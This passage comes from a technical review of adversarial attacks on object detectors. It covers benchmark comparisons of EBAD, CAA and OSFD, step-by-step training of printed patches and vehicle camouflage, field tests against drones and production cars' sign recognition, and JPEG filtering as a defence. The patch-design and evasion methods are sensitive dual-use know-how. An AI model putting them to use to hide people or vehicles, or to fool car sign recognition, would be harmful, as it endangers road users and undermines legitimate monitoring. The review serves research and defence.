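3. Adjust the surrogates' weights to reduce that distance, and compute the perturbation again.
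4. Stop when the target makes the intended mistake or the queries run out.

EBAD can give more weight to a surrogate that resembles the target. Nguyen and colleagues class it as a black-box attack, but Winter and colleagues call it grey-box because it needs the target's loss, which an ordinary user of a detector wouldn't see.

More queries don't always do more damage. When Nguyen and colleagues used YOLOv3 as both surrogate and target, EBAD lowered the detector's mAP by 25.75% with one query and by 21.97% with ten. The perturbation started at the maximum size and shrank to about half that over the later steps. The researchers suggest that the attack was still optimizing for its wrong label, which isn't the same as minimizing mAP.

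CAA (Context-Aware Transfer Attack, 2022) is also a mislabelling attack that uses several surrogates, but it exploits the fact that certain objects usually appear together. Suppose the attacker wants a detector to label a bus as a boat. The cars around the bus suggest a street, and the detector may have learned to use that evidence. CAA therefore selects "helper objects" that often appear with the victim object and perturbs the picture so that their labels change too.

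### The CEA benchmark

Published results for these attacks are hard to compare because each team chose its own images, detectors and definition of success. In February 2026, Winter and colleagues at CEA, a French public research organisation, published a benchmark that runs the attacks under the same conditions. Its seven detectors were all trained on COCO, and the test images came from VOC 2007. A detection counted if its IoU was at least 0.5.

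The benchmark reports two scores in addition to mAP. APloc is average precision with all the classes merged into one, so it measures whether the boxes are in the right places, regardless of their labels. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the number of objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly, divided by the number of objects in the pictures. If there are ten objects, and the detector puts good boxes around eight and labels six of those correctly, the CSR is 60%.

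CSR is not entirely independent of localisation, although Winter and colleagues present it as a measure of classification alone. The two objects without a box also lower it. An attack that hid every object would reduce CSR to zero without causing any wrong labels.

The two scores are still useful together. EBAD reduced YOLOv3's CSR by 51.0% but its APloc by only 19.5%, as expected from an attack that changes labels and leaves boxes alone. OSFD reduced APloc from 79.6% to about 5% and CSR from 85.8% to about 26%. YOLOv3 was thus still finding and correctly labelling about a quarter of the objects, so by the formula for average precision, APloc could fall that low only if there were roughly four or more false boxes for each correct one.

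The table gives the relative drop in mAP, in per cent. A dagger marks results where the attack used that detector's own gradients.

| Detector (backbone) | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 | OSFD made on YOLOv3 | OSFD made on Faster R-CNN | OSFD made on Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 75.8 | 92.1† | 74.5† | 91.3† | 70.4 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-50) | 79.3 | 95.7† | 72.5† | 90.7 | 95.7† | 89.8 |
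| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DETR (ResNet-50) | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 |
| Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4† |
| YOLOX (CSPNet) | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| DINO (Swin-L) | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 |

FCOS is an anchor-free one-stage detector, YOLOX is a later member of the YOLO family, and Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN. Swin is a transformer backbone, and the others in the table are convolutional. CAA and EBAD both used YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates. The EBAD column shows results for the version that also queried YOLOv3.

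OSFD transfers far better than CAA or EBAD. A perturbation made on YOLOv3 alone reduces DETR's mAP by 89.5% and YOLOX's by 84.3%. CAA is extremely effective on its own surrogates but reduces YOLOX's mAP by only 10.6%. Winter and colleagues conclude that EBAD transfers better than CAA, but the evidence is thin. EBAD is ahead by about a point on Mask R-CNN, YOLOX and DINO, and CAA is slightly ahead on DETR and FCOS.

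None of these attacks is fast enough for live video. On one graphics card, EBAD took an average of 17 seconds per picture, OSFD took 44 and CAA took 84.

The benchmark also includes Phantom Sponges, an attack meant to slow detectors down, which reduced the seven detectors' mAP by only 2.3% to 19.1%. It includes no recent vanishing attack because Winter and colleagues found none with public code.

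Their APloc and CSR results probably contain a copying error. The rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical in every column, although the two detectors have different mAP scores under every attack. Only the mAP figures are reliable for these two detectors.

### Do modern transformers resist?

Winter and colleagues conclude that none of the attacks they tested transfer to modern transformer detectors such as DINO, a broader claim than their figures support.

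DETR, which has a transformer in its later stages, loses about 90% of its mAP to OSFD whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone loses 85.5% to a perturbation made on YOLOv3, which is entirely convolutional. So neither a transformer backbone nor a transformer in the later stages is enough to protect a detector. DINO is the only detector in the benchmark with both, and it differs from the others in many other ways, so its results can't isolate the effect of combining them.

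OSFD also works against DINO. The perturbation made on Mask R-CNN lowers DINO's mAP by 40.2%, from 89.6% to about 54%, which is well below what the much older YOLOv3 scores on clean pictures. The paper's discussion gives DINO's loss as 27.3%, but that figure is for the perturbation made on YOLOv3.

Mask R-CNN is also the only surrogate with a Swin backbone, and the table shows a similar pattern for ResNet-50. FCOS and DETR both have a ResNet-50 backbone, and OSFD degrades both most when the surrogate is Faster R-CNN, which has one too. This is plausible because OSFD distorts the features a backbone produces. It suggests that guessing the target's backbone helps an attacker, even if the rest of the detector is different. However, there are only a few such pairs, and the Swin models in Mask R-CNN and DINO are of very different sizes.

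None of the perturbations used against DINO in this benchmark were made on DINO or a close relative, because the public code for OSFD, EBAD and CAA runs on older versions of MMDetection, which don't include the newest detectors. EBAD didn't query DINO either, only YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN, which were already among its surrogates, so the 4.5% in the table measures transfer alone.

When attackers do have access, transformer detectors fail like any others. A white-box attack in *NumbOD*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, cut the score of Deformable DETR, a successor to DETR, from 60.79% to 1.69% on COCO. DINO's good results may therefore be due largely to how little it resembles the available surrogates. If so, its advantage would shrink once attackers use newer detectors as surrogates.

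### Which designs resist best

Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer with only one attack, EBAD, but on more detectors. In one experiment, they used each of seven detectors to attack itself and the other six, with 500 COCO pictures and ten queries, changing pixel values by at most 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. In another, they added random noise with the same limit to the full set of 5,000 pictures. The table gives the relative drops in mAP as percentages.

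| Target | EBAD made on the target itself | EBAD made on the other six (mean) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.44 | 9.96 | 5.85 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 22.83 | 5.10 | 2.84 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 43.38 | 4.41 | 2.41 |
| RetinaNet | 27.40 | 11.10 | 5.78 |
| FCOS | 18.27 | 6.62 | 4.41 |
| DETR | 8.01 | 7.85 | 5.54 |
| GLIP (Swin-T) | 14.85 | 4.58 | 3.26 |

(RetinaNet is another one-stage detector, MobileNet is a small backbone, and GLIP is a recent detector that also learned from text.)

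A detector's resistance to white-box attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance to transfer attacks. YOLOv3 with MobileNet is the detector most affected by attacks that use its gradients, but the least affected by transfer attacks. DETR loses about 8% under both kinds of attack.

For every detector, random noise does more than half as much damage as the average transferred perturbation. With a single surrogate and a small budget, EBAD does only modestly more damage than noise. Winter and colleagues don't report a noise baseline, but losses of 80% or 90% under OSFD are far too large for noise to have caused.

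Nguyen and colleagues then tested perturbations made with groups of surrogates on 26 detectors and found that newer detectors generally lost less. With four surrogates, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone lost 23.29% and DETR lost 25.47%. The large version of GLIP lost 6.33%. The larger of two versions of Grounding DINO, which builds on DINO and was also trained on text, lost 6.06%.

Neither the use of transformers nor the age of the model explains this alone. The large version of RTMDet, a recent convolutional detector, lost 9.88%, much less than the transformer-based DETR, and the old YOLOv3 with its small MobileNet backbone lost 9.45%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that newer architectures and larger training sets may both help, but their experiment can't separate the two.

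Resistance also varied with object size. The version of Grounding DINO that lost 6.06% overall lost 3.46% on large objects and 14.19% on small ones (those covering less than 32 by 32 pixels). Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because the figures by size include strict IoU thresholds, which penalize small boxes most. An average over all sizes is still too optimistic for a system that has to find distant people or vehicles.

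DetectSec, a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, covered 13 attacks and 18 detectors, six of them one-stage and 12 two-stage. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, only two of the attacks were made for object detectors, and the rest came from image classification. The study also predates EBAD and OSFD, so a ranking based on it wouldn't show which detector designs resist these newer attacks.

The newer results give little support to the older idea that two-stage detectors are harder to attack. In the table above, transferred perturbations degrade the two-stage Faster R-CNN more than the one-stage FCOS and both versions of YOLOv3, also one-stage, but slightly less than RetinaNet, another one-stage detector.

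### Why the rankings change

A detector can be among the most robust to one attack and lose most of its performance to another. In Winter and colleagues' benchmark, YOLOX loses 12.1% to EBAD and 84.3% to OSFD, and Mask R-CNN loses 17.1% and 85.5%. If the benchmark had included only EBAD and CAA, it would have suggested that newer detectors generally resist transferred attacks, but with OSFD included, only DINO does. Nguyen and colleagues' finding about newer detectors needs the same caution because it rests on EBAD.

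DETR's 8.01% loss in the white-box test is another example. It was the smallest loss of the seven detectors, but AFOG reduced DETR's mAP by about nine tenths under a slightly smaller perturbation limit. The small loss after ten steps of EBAD therefore reflects the attack's weakness more than DETR's robustness.

The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. CAA and EBAD reduce DETR's mAP by almost the same amount, 54.7% and 53.9%. CAA does much more damage by APloc, with a drop of 35.2% against 20.1%, but EBAD does more by CSR, with 34.3% against 28.7%. Winter and colleagues explain that changing the context of a picture, as CAA does, sometimes makes the detector report extra objects. Those false boxes lower APloc but don't affect CSR.

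Studies also differ in how they apply the budget, ε. With ε = 10, CAA reduced YOLOv3's mAP by 83.8% in Winter and colleagues' tests and by 16.09% in Nguyen and colleagues', although both teams used Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as surrogates. Winter and colleagues applied ε to each step of the computation, and the largest change in a finished picture averaged 43.5. Nguyen and colleagues list CAA among the attacks whose total change they limited to 10.

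But this can't be the whole explanation. EBAD's ε limits the total change in both studies, yet with ε = 10 EBAD reduced YOLOv3's mAP by 71% in one and 19.7% in the other. Nguyen and colleagues stopped after ten queries and used COCO images, which are more crowded than VOC's. EBAD tries to make the detector mislabel a chosen object, so it may leave more correct detections untouched in a crowded image. Neither study varied these settings one at a time, and their figures shouldn't be combined in a single ranking.

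Both studies also used detectors trained on COCO, so every surrogate and target shared the same training images. An operator's model trained on private footage may differ more from any public surrogate. Winter and colleagues leave transfer between datasets as an open question.

### What ε doesn't tell about visibility

An attack with a larger ε isn't necessarily easier to see, because ε usually doesn't measure how many values change or what pattern they form. If an attacker changes one colour value in a picture of 500 by 500 pixels by 50 steps, the L∞ norm and the total change (L2) are both 50, and nobody will notice. If the attacker changes all 750,000 values by 7, the L∞ norm is only 7, but the L2 norm is 7 × √750,000, or about 6,062.

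Winter and colleagues therefore also measured visibility with LPIPS, a score that compares two pictures by the features an image-classification network extracts from them. It is 0 for identical pictures and rises as they look less alike. Earlier research found that it matches human judgement better than older measures. Winter and colleagues informally observed that perturbations with an average score below 0.2 were hard to see and that those above 0.3 left visible artefacts.

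| Attack | Largest change (L∞) | Total change (L2) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD made on YOLOv3, ε = 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |

OSFD has the smallest maximum pixel change (L∞) of any attack in the table, but it is almost twice as visible as EBAD with ε = 10 when measured by LPIPS. It is also more visible by LPIPS than CAA with ε = 10, whose maximum change is six times as large. L2 matches LPIPS more closely than L∞ does, and Winter and colleagues suggest that L2 would be a better limit on attacks.

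The comparison is somewhat unfair to OSFD because the attack resizes pictures. Winter and colleagues measured its largest change at the resized scale, but measured L2 and LPIPS after returning the pictures to their original size. VOC pictures are rarely larger than 500 by 500 pixels, and at that size, limiting the largest change to 7 allows an L2 of at most 6,062. The reported average is 8,256, so resizing must have increased the L2, and it may have raised LPIPS too.

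Even with that handicap, OSFD is less visible than the versions of CAA and EBAD in the main comparison, which both used ε = 30. It also transfers much better, so its advantage comes from what it attacks, not from a larger perturbation.

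## Printed patches, clothing and other changes to the scene

Every attack described so far changes a picture after the camera has taken it, so the attacker needs access to the file or the video stream. Someone without that access can still change the scene, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign, wearing a patterned shirt or repainting a car. Most of these attacks use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one area. A patch has no ε, but it is limited by its size and by how much of the pattern survives printing and photography.

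Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, express the difference in a formula. In a digital attack the detector receives x + δ, the clean picture plus the perturbation. In a physical attack it receives

x + T_P2D(T_D2P(δ))

T_D2P turns the digital pattern δ into a physical object by printing or painting, and T_P2D turns the object back into pixels when a camera photographs it. The attacker computes δ digitally and has to guess how these two steps will change it.

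### From the printer to the detector

Printers reproduce fewer colours than screens display, so a vivid green in the file may come out dull on paper. Sunlight, shade and street lamps change the colours again.

A patch loses visible detail as it gets farther from the camera. If a camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees, a 40-centimetre patch is about 133 pixels wide at 5 metres but only 13 pixels wide at 50 metres, too few to show most of its pattern. A flat patch turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide, and a patch printed on cloth also folds. If a person walks across the view at 1.4 metres per second, the patch moves almost 3 centimetres during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, which blurs any finer detail.

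The camera's processor then reduces noise, adjusts the colours and compresses the picture, and the detector resizes it. When AFOG's perturbation was added directly to digital images, resizing alone undid most of its effect on DETR.

### Training a patch over random transformations

The usual remedy is to train the patch on many simulated views of itself. Athalye and colleagues (2018) called this expectation over transformation and used it to 3D-print a turtle that a vision model classified as a rifle. Instead of minimizing the loss on one picture, the attacker minimizes its average:

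min over δ of E[L(f(t(x, δ)), y)]

Here f is the detector, y is the output the attacker wants (such as "no person"), and t is a random transformation that puts the patch into picture x and alters its appearance. E is the average over pictures and transformations. The training runs as follows:

1. Take a photograph and paste the current patch onto the object.
2. Change the patch's size, angle, brightness and contrast at random, and add some noise.
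3. Run the detector and compute the loss.
4. Back-propagate through the detector and the random changes to the patch, and adjust its colours.
5. Repeat with other photographs and other random changes until the average loss stops falling.

For example, one pattern might lower a person's confidence score from 0.90 to 0.05 when the camera faces it directly, but only to 0.85 from the side. Another might lower it to 0.30 from both positions. The average score is 0.45 with the first pattern and 0.30 with the second, so the training favours the second. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the second pattern hides the person from a camera in either position, although it is much weaker than the first when the camera faces it directly.

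The loss for a printed patch usually has three terms:

L = L_det + αL_print + βL_smooth

L_det measures how strongly the detector still responds to the object. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as (log Σ exp(S))², where S stands for the confidence scores of all predicted boxes, whatever their label, that overlap the object with an IoU above 0.3. A box with a score of 0.9 has about twice as much influence on the gradient as one with a score of 0.2, so the attack works mainly on the boxes most likely to remain as detections.

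L_print adds up, over all the pixels in the patch, the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour that the printer can produce. A patch full of unprintable colours therefore scores badly even if it works perfectly on screen. (Liu and colleagues leave this term out.)

L_smooth penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel, Liu and colleagues square the differences from the pixel below and the pixel to the right, add the squares and take the square root. A 100-by-100 checkerboard of single black and white pixels scores about 14,000. A square of the same size that is black on one side and white on the other scores about 100, because only the pixels along the boundary between the two colours add to the score. Distance and blur also degrade the second pattern far less.

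The weights α and β set how much effectiveness on screen the attacker gives up for a pattern that still works when printed. When Liu and colleagues removed the smoothness term from their attack, its success rates fell by 13 or 14 percentage points even in simulation.

### From stop signs to whole vehicles

Researchers began with traffic signs. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues published RP2, which uses stickers to hide a stop sign from YOLOv2. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists RP2's reported success rate as 63.5% on the model whose gradients were used to design the stickers and 18.9% on another model. Such rates are usually the percentage of individual frames in which the detector misses the sign. Later sign attacks had higher reported success rates on other models. SIB (2019) reached 60.5% on its own model and 46.1%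 on others, and FTE (2022) reached 98.8% and 89.8%.

A patch doesn't have to touch the object. DPatch, also from 2018, can sit anywhere in the picture and makes the detector miss everything else. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a patch of this kind reduced YOLO's mAP from 65.70% to 0.02%. That patch was added to the image digitally, so printing and photography didn't weaken it.

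In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) trained a patch to hide people from YOLO. People are harder targets than stop signs because no two look the same. When a person carried the patch printed on a sheet of paper, YOLO no longer detected them. By 2020 researchers were putting such patterns on clothing. One project, Universal Physical Camouflage, trained several patches against Faster R-CNN to cover different parts of the body.

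Flat patches work only when the camera is more or less in front of them, so attacks on vehicles moved to patterns that cover the whole surface. To design one, the attacker needs a 3D model of the car and a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the car from any angle and lets gradients pass back through the drawing. The attacker can then calculate how changing the colour of each spot on the bodywork would affect the detector's confidence score, and train the pattern on views from every side.

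### Old attacks, new detectors

These attacks are hard to compare outdoors because no two tests have the same sun, shadows and camera position. Lian and colleagues re-created 23 of them in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tested them against 48 detectors. Each pattern appeared in the same scenes, with ten kinds of weather, eight viewing directions, five distances and two camera heights.

They measured success mainly by the relative drop in recall. Recall suits hiding attacks because it is not affected by boxes drawn around nonexistent objects, which misled researchers in earlier work on backdoors.

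Averaged over the attacks, detectors lost up to half their recall on vehicles but less than a fifth on pedestrians. ACTIVE, a vehicle camouflage from 2023, scored above 70%, while some other vehicle patterns scored below 20%. A few of those were designed for aerial images or to mislead systems that estimate depth, so their low scores aren't surprising. Most of the patterns for people, including those on clothing, also scored below 20%. The best pattern for people was AdvTexture, which was designed to allow for the shape of the body. Lian and colleagues think the gap between vehicles and people exists mostly because the stronger vehicle attacks were trained in three dimensions, while most of the attacks on people were flat.

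Recent YOLO versions and RTMDet were among the most resistant detectors. High accuracy on clean pictures didn't reliably go with resistance.

Many attacks did worse in this benchmark than in the papers that introduced them, which Lian and colleagues suggest is due to the newer detectors and the wider range of views. Most of the patterns were made against older models, so the benchmark mainly measures how well they transfer to newer ones. An attacker who computed a new pattern against a current YOLO model might do much better. The tests were also run in a simulator, without printed patterns or a real camera lens.

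APRICOT, which the US defence research agency DARPA later distributed, is a public set of photographs of printed patches in real places. In *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026) used it to compare YOLO11m, a convolutional detector, with RT-DETR-50, a transformer. RT-DETR scored slightly higher on both of their accuracy measures (0.17 and 0.13, against 0.15 and 0.12) and made 1,417 detections that they counted as robust, against 1,052 for YOLO11m.

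However, RT-DETR mislabelled 406 objects and YOLO11m 123. If every object a model found was either labelled correctly or mislabelled, RT-DETR got 22% of its labels wrong and YOLO11m 10%. The study describes this as a trade-off between finding objects and labelling them. Without scores for the same scenes with no patches, readers cannot tell how much of either model's poor accuracy the patches caused.

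### One camouflage for many detectors

Physical attacks transfer badly for the same reasons as digital ones, and also because a camouflage can change only the surface of one object, while a digital attack can change every pixel. If the gradients from two surrogate models point towards opposite colours for the same car door, averaging them may nearly cancel them out.

Liu and colleagues tried to solve this in three steps, starting with the choice of surrogates. For each pair of candidate detectors, they measured the cosine similarity between the gradients, which is 1 when the gradients would change the pattern in the same direction and −1 when they would change it in opposite directions. They then picked YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet, which had low similarity to one another. Two closely related surrogates, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, gave far worse transfer than two dissimilar ones,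 and adding a fifth surrogate to the chosen four helped very little.

Next, they divided the car's surface into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and reconciled the gradients separately in each, because the models' gradients may conflict on the door but not on the roof. This worked better than treating the whole surface at once and raised the success rate on the surrogates from 62.90% to 76.81%. Finally, they hid random blocks of the pattern during training so that the attack couldn't depend on a few spots. As in OSFD, part of the loss targets the detector's internal features.

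| Detectors under attack | Success in simulation | Success on a scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Other convolutional detectors | 82.08% | 72.76% |
| Other transformer detectors | 79.99% | 70.63% |

The attack succeeded more often on unfamiliar models than on its own surrogate models, probably because the selection method favours models that are unlike the rest, and some of those are hard to fool. The simulated tests covered distances from 5 to 40 metres and every direction around the car. The side view was the hardest for most of the earlier attacks, and the new attack lost less effectiveness there.

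These are strong results for transfer, but the physical test used a 1:18 model car wrapped in printed film. A full-size car has dirt and reflections on it and is much farther from the camera. Liu and colleagues also count an attack as successful whenever confidence falls below 50%, which includes a car with a score of 0.45 that a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would still report.

### A Jeep in the desert

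In 2022 RAND, an American policy research organisation, examined whether these methods would help an enemy hide from US forces. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic work implies.

Researchers trained three versions of Faster R-CNN on overhead images and computed patches with full access to each model. The patches cut detection to almost zero on all three when added digitally to images. The researchers then printed them, fixed them to a Jeep Wrangler and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. At about 100 feet, the patches disrupted the bounding boxes, and the detectors split the Jeep into two objects. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

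The detectors weren't ideal for this test. None had a "Jeep" class, two were not designed for desert scenes, and one often labeled the Jeep a building. But all three usually put a box in the right place when there was no patch, so the comparison still shows how much less effective the attack was in the desert than on the computer.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work at the distances of real military surveillance. The size needed depends on the camera as well as the distance. A telephoto lens that makes a vehicle at 25,000 feet look as large as one at 100 feet would also make the patch's pattern visible again. But the operator decides what resolution the detector works at. Zhang and colleagues recommend running several models at different scales, or one that can recognise vehicles that appear so small that any patch on them is a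 blur.

They also argue that a moving vehicle couldn't stay hidden for long. If a patch works in 99% of frames, the detector finds the vehicle in one frame out of every hundred, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes errors in different frames are unrelated. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could go unseen for much longer than 3.3 seconds.

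The report lists the attacker's need for knowledge as another obstacle, but in its own experiment, an attacker who knew neither the training data nor the design of a simple image classifier still cut its accuracy from 73% to 18%. An attacker with full knowledge cut it to 8%. The experiment used small pictures, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these may have been so uniform that the first attacker's substitute model came out very similar to the target.

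They also argue that the defender has more than one sensor. A printed patch does not affect radar. Radar can be fooled in other ways, but in a simulated test these were easy to counter. Small metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a radar-image detector's mAP from 57% to 32%, and retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. However, someone has to notice the attack before the detector can be retrained, which is difficult when the only effect is that vehicles go undetected.

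### Four production cars

Wang and colleagues, whose figures for the early stop-sign attacks appear above, tested three of those attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) on four consumer cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They presented the work in 2025 at NDSS, a computer-security conference. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, including one that could do both, so there were five functions to attack. The researchers re-created each attack with two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and drove each car past each sign three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

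Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on every run. The other two, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5, succeeded on all three runs against the same car's stop-sign function. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer between models. FTE fooled none of the cars, although it had reportedly fooled a commercial car in 2022.

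The re-created attacks scored 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% on the models used in the original papers, close to or above the published figures, so poor replication is an unlikely explanation.

The driving conditions were easy for the cars. The team tested them on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons at 5 mph, the speed limit there. A car 50 metres from a sign has about 22 seconds to recognise it at that speed, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. An attack that failed in these tests might therefore still hide a sign from a faster car.

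Wang and colleagues say their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, but they tested one model from each of four brands, so it is better read as an upper limit on what they covered.

### One glimpse is enough

Part of the explanation may be that these cars store what they have recognised. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 to 3 seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as though the sign were there. Their systems kept the sign in memory until the car had passed its position, whereas ordinary tracking, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, typically keeps a lost object for less than 3 seconds.

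To hide a sign from such a system, the attack has to work during the whole approach. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and suppose the attack works with probability x in each. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five independent stretches of video. A hiding attack, which must work in all five, succeeds 3% of the time, while a false sign, which needs to work in only one, succeeds 97% of the time. A frame-by-frame score would rate both attacks at 50%.

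Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of this formula, in which x varies with distance, to measurements of printed signs outdoors. RP2 hid the stop sign from the model it was designed to fool in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers earlier detections would therefore almost certainly register the sign as it drew near.

| Hiding attack | Own model, by frame | Own model, with memory | Six other models, by frame | Six other models, with memory |
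|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The formula treats the result for each stretch as independent. On the road, the results are probably correlated, since a pattern that fools a particular model at 20 metres is more likely to fool it at 15. That would make hiding attacks more successful than the table suggests. The cars' own results are consistent with this correlation, because every combination worked on either all three runs or none.

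Memory also can't explain why the results differed among the four cars. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car on which any attack worked had memory. Differences between the cars' detectors must matter at least as much, but Wang and colleagues couldn't examine them because the systems are closed.

Memory of earlier frames only helps if the software uses it well. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a crash that involved no attack. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the system changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. An attack that makes an object's label keep changing could be dangerous in a system built that way, even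 if the detector reports an object in every frame.

### The case that the risk remains

The low success rates come from tests of hiding attacks. Memory makes those attacks harder but makes false signs easier, because a false sign only has to fool the car once before the system stores it like a real one. With the memory formula, the version of SIB that makes signs appear scores 87.6% on its own model and 64.2% on others, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for the version that hides them. Attacks that add false objects are probably easier than hiding attacks, but neither sceptical study tested them. Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the four cars, and RAND left decoys out of its study.

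An average over many cars is also a poor guide to the danger to one car model. An attacker can buy or rent a car of that model, try dozens of patterns in private and use only the one that works. If every car of that model runs the same software, the pattern should work on the others too. Two of the six hiding attacks on one car's stop-sign function succeeded every time, and the attackers needed no knowledge of its detector.

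The earlier paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed speed-limit signs, altered in ways meant to be less noticeable to people, consistently misled a commercial car in real driving. The alterations made the car misread the signs rather than miss them. Wang and colleagues didn't test this kind of attack either, and its outcome would depend on whether a later reading replaces the stored one.

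The attacks are also improving. The three that failed on most of the production cars each used one surrogate model at a time. Liu and colleagues' camouflage used four and transferred much better, though only to standalone detectors and not to a complete car. In another simulated test, they trained one pattern against a detector and a depth-estimation model together. It reduced the detector's average precision on the car from 93.78% to 46.13% and caused large errors in the estimated distance. A second check that uses the same camera may therefore fail along with the first. Radar would be unaffected, but Wang and colleagues searched the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and, for 12 of them, found no evidence that the function used anything except a camera.

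## Filtering the image before the detector sees it

An operator whose system relies only on a camera can still filter each image before it reaches the detector. This works with any model and requires no retraining. The easiest filter to add is JPEG compression, which almost any camera or computer can already do. Researchers have also trained some networks to clean images and others to find printed patches and cut them out.

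### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less accurately than broad shapes, because people are less likely to notice the loss. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, describe the process:

1. Convert each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. Halve the resolution of the two colour channels.
2. Split each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
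3. Express each block as a sum of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from a uniform tone to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern gets a number, its coefficient, for how strongly it appears in the block.
4. Divide each coefficient by a step size and round the result to the nearest whole number.
5. To display the picture, multiply each whole number by its step size and reverse the other steps.

Rounding causes all the loss apart from the halved colour resolution. At quality 50, the brightness step size is 16 for the uniform tone and 99 for the finest checkerboard. Quality 75 halves these steps and quality 25 doubles them.

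Suppose a coefficient is 32 and its step size is 16. Dividing gives exactly 2, so JPEG returns 32. If a perturbation raises the coefficient to 37, dividing gives 2.3, which rounds to 2, so JPEG still returns 32 and the perturbation is removed. If the perturbation raises the coefficient to 41, dividing gives 2.6, which rounds to 3, so JPEG returns 48 and the attacker's change of 9 grows to 16. A coefficient that starts at 39 needs to rise by only 2 for JPEG to return 48 instead of 32.

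By the same arithmetic, a uniform change in brightness is more likely to survive compression than a fine pattern. If every pixel in a block becomes brighter by 2 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, the uniform-tone coefficient rises by 16, and all of that change survives at quality 50. Changing each pixel by up to 4 steps can move the coefficient for the finest checkerboard by at most about 26. That coefficient is usually close to zero in a photograph, so dividing by 99 and rounding removes the change. With 8 steps per pixel, the maximum is about 53, just over half of 99, so the change can survive.

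### How much accuracy compression restores

*A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) tested compression at quality 75 against the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues on an image classifier. The classifier correctly labelled 58% of clean photographs.

| Change to each pixel value (0 to 255) | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy after the attack and JPEG |
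|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% |

Compression reversed most of the damage from the smallest perturbation but much less from the larger ones, which Dziugaite and colleagues describe as still barely visible.

They suggest that JPEG works because nearly all the training photographs had been compressed with it. A perturbation probably moves a picture outside the set of images that JPEG can produce, and compressing it again moves it back. They also checked whether any change of the same size would help. For each attacked picture, they took the changes JPEG had made, shuffled them and added them to the picture. Accuracy was 7%, compared with 23% without any filter.

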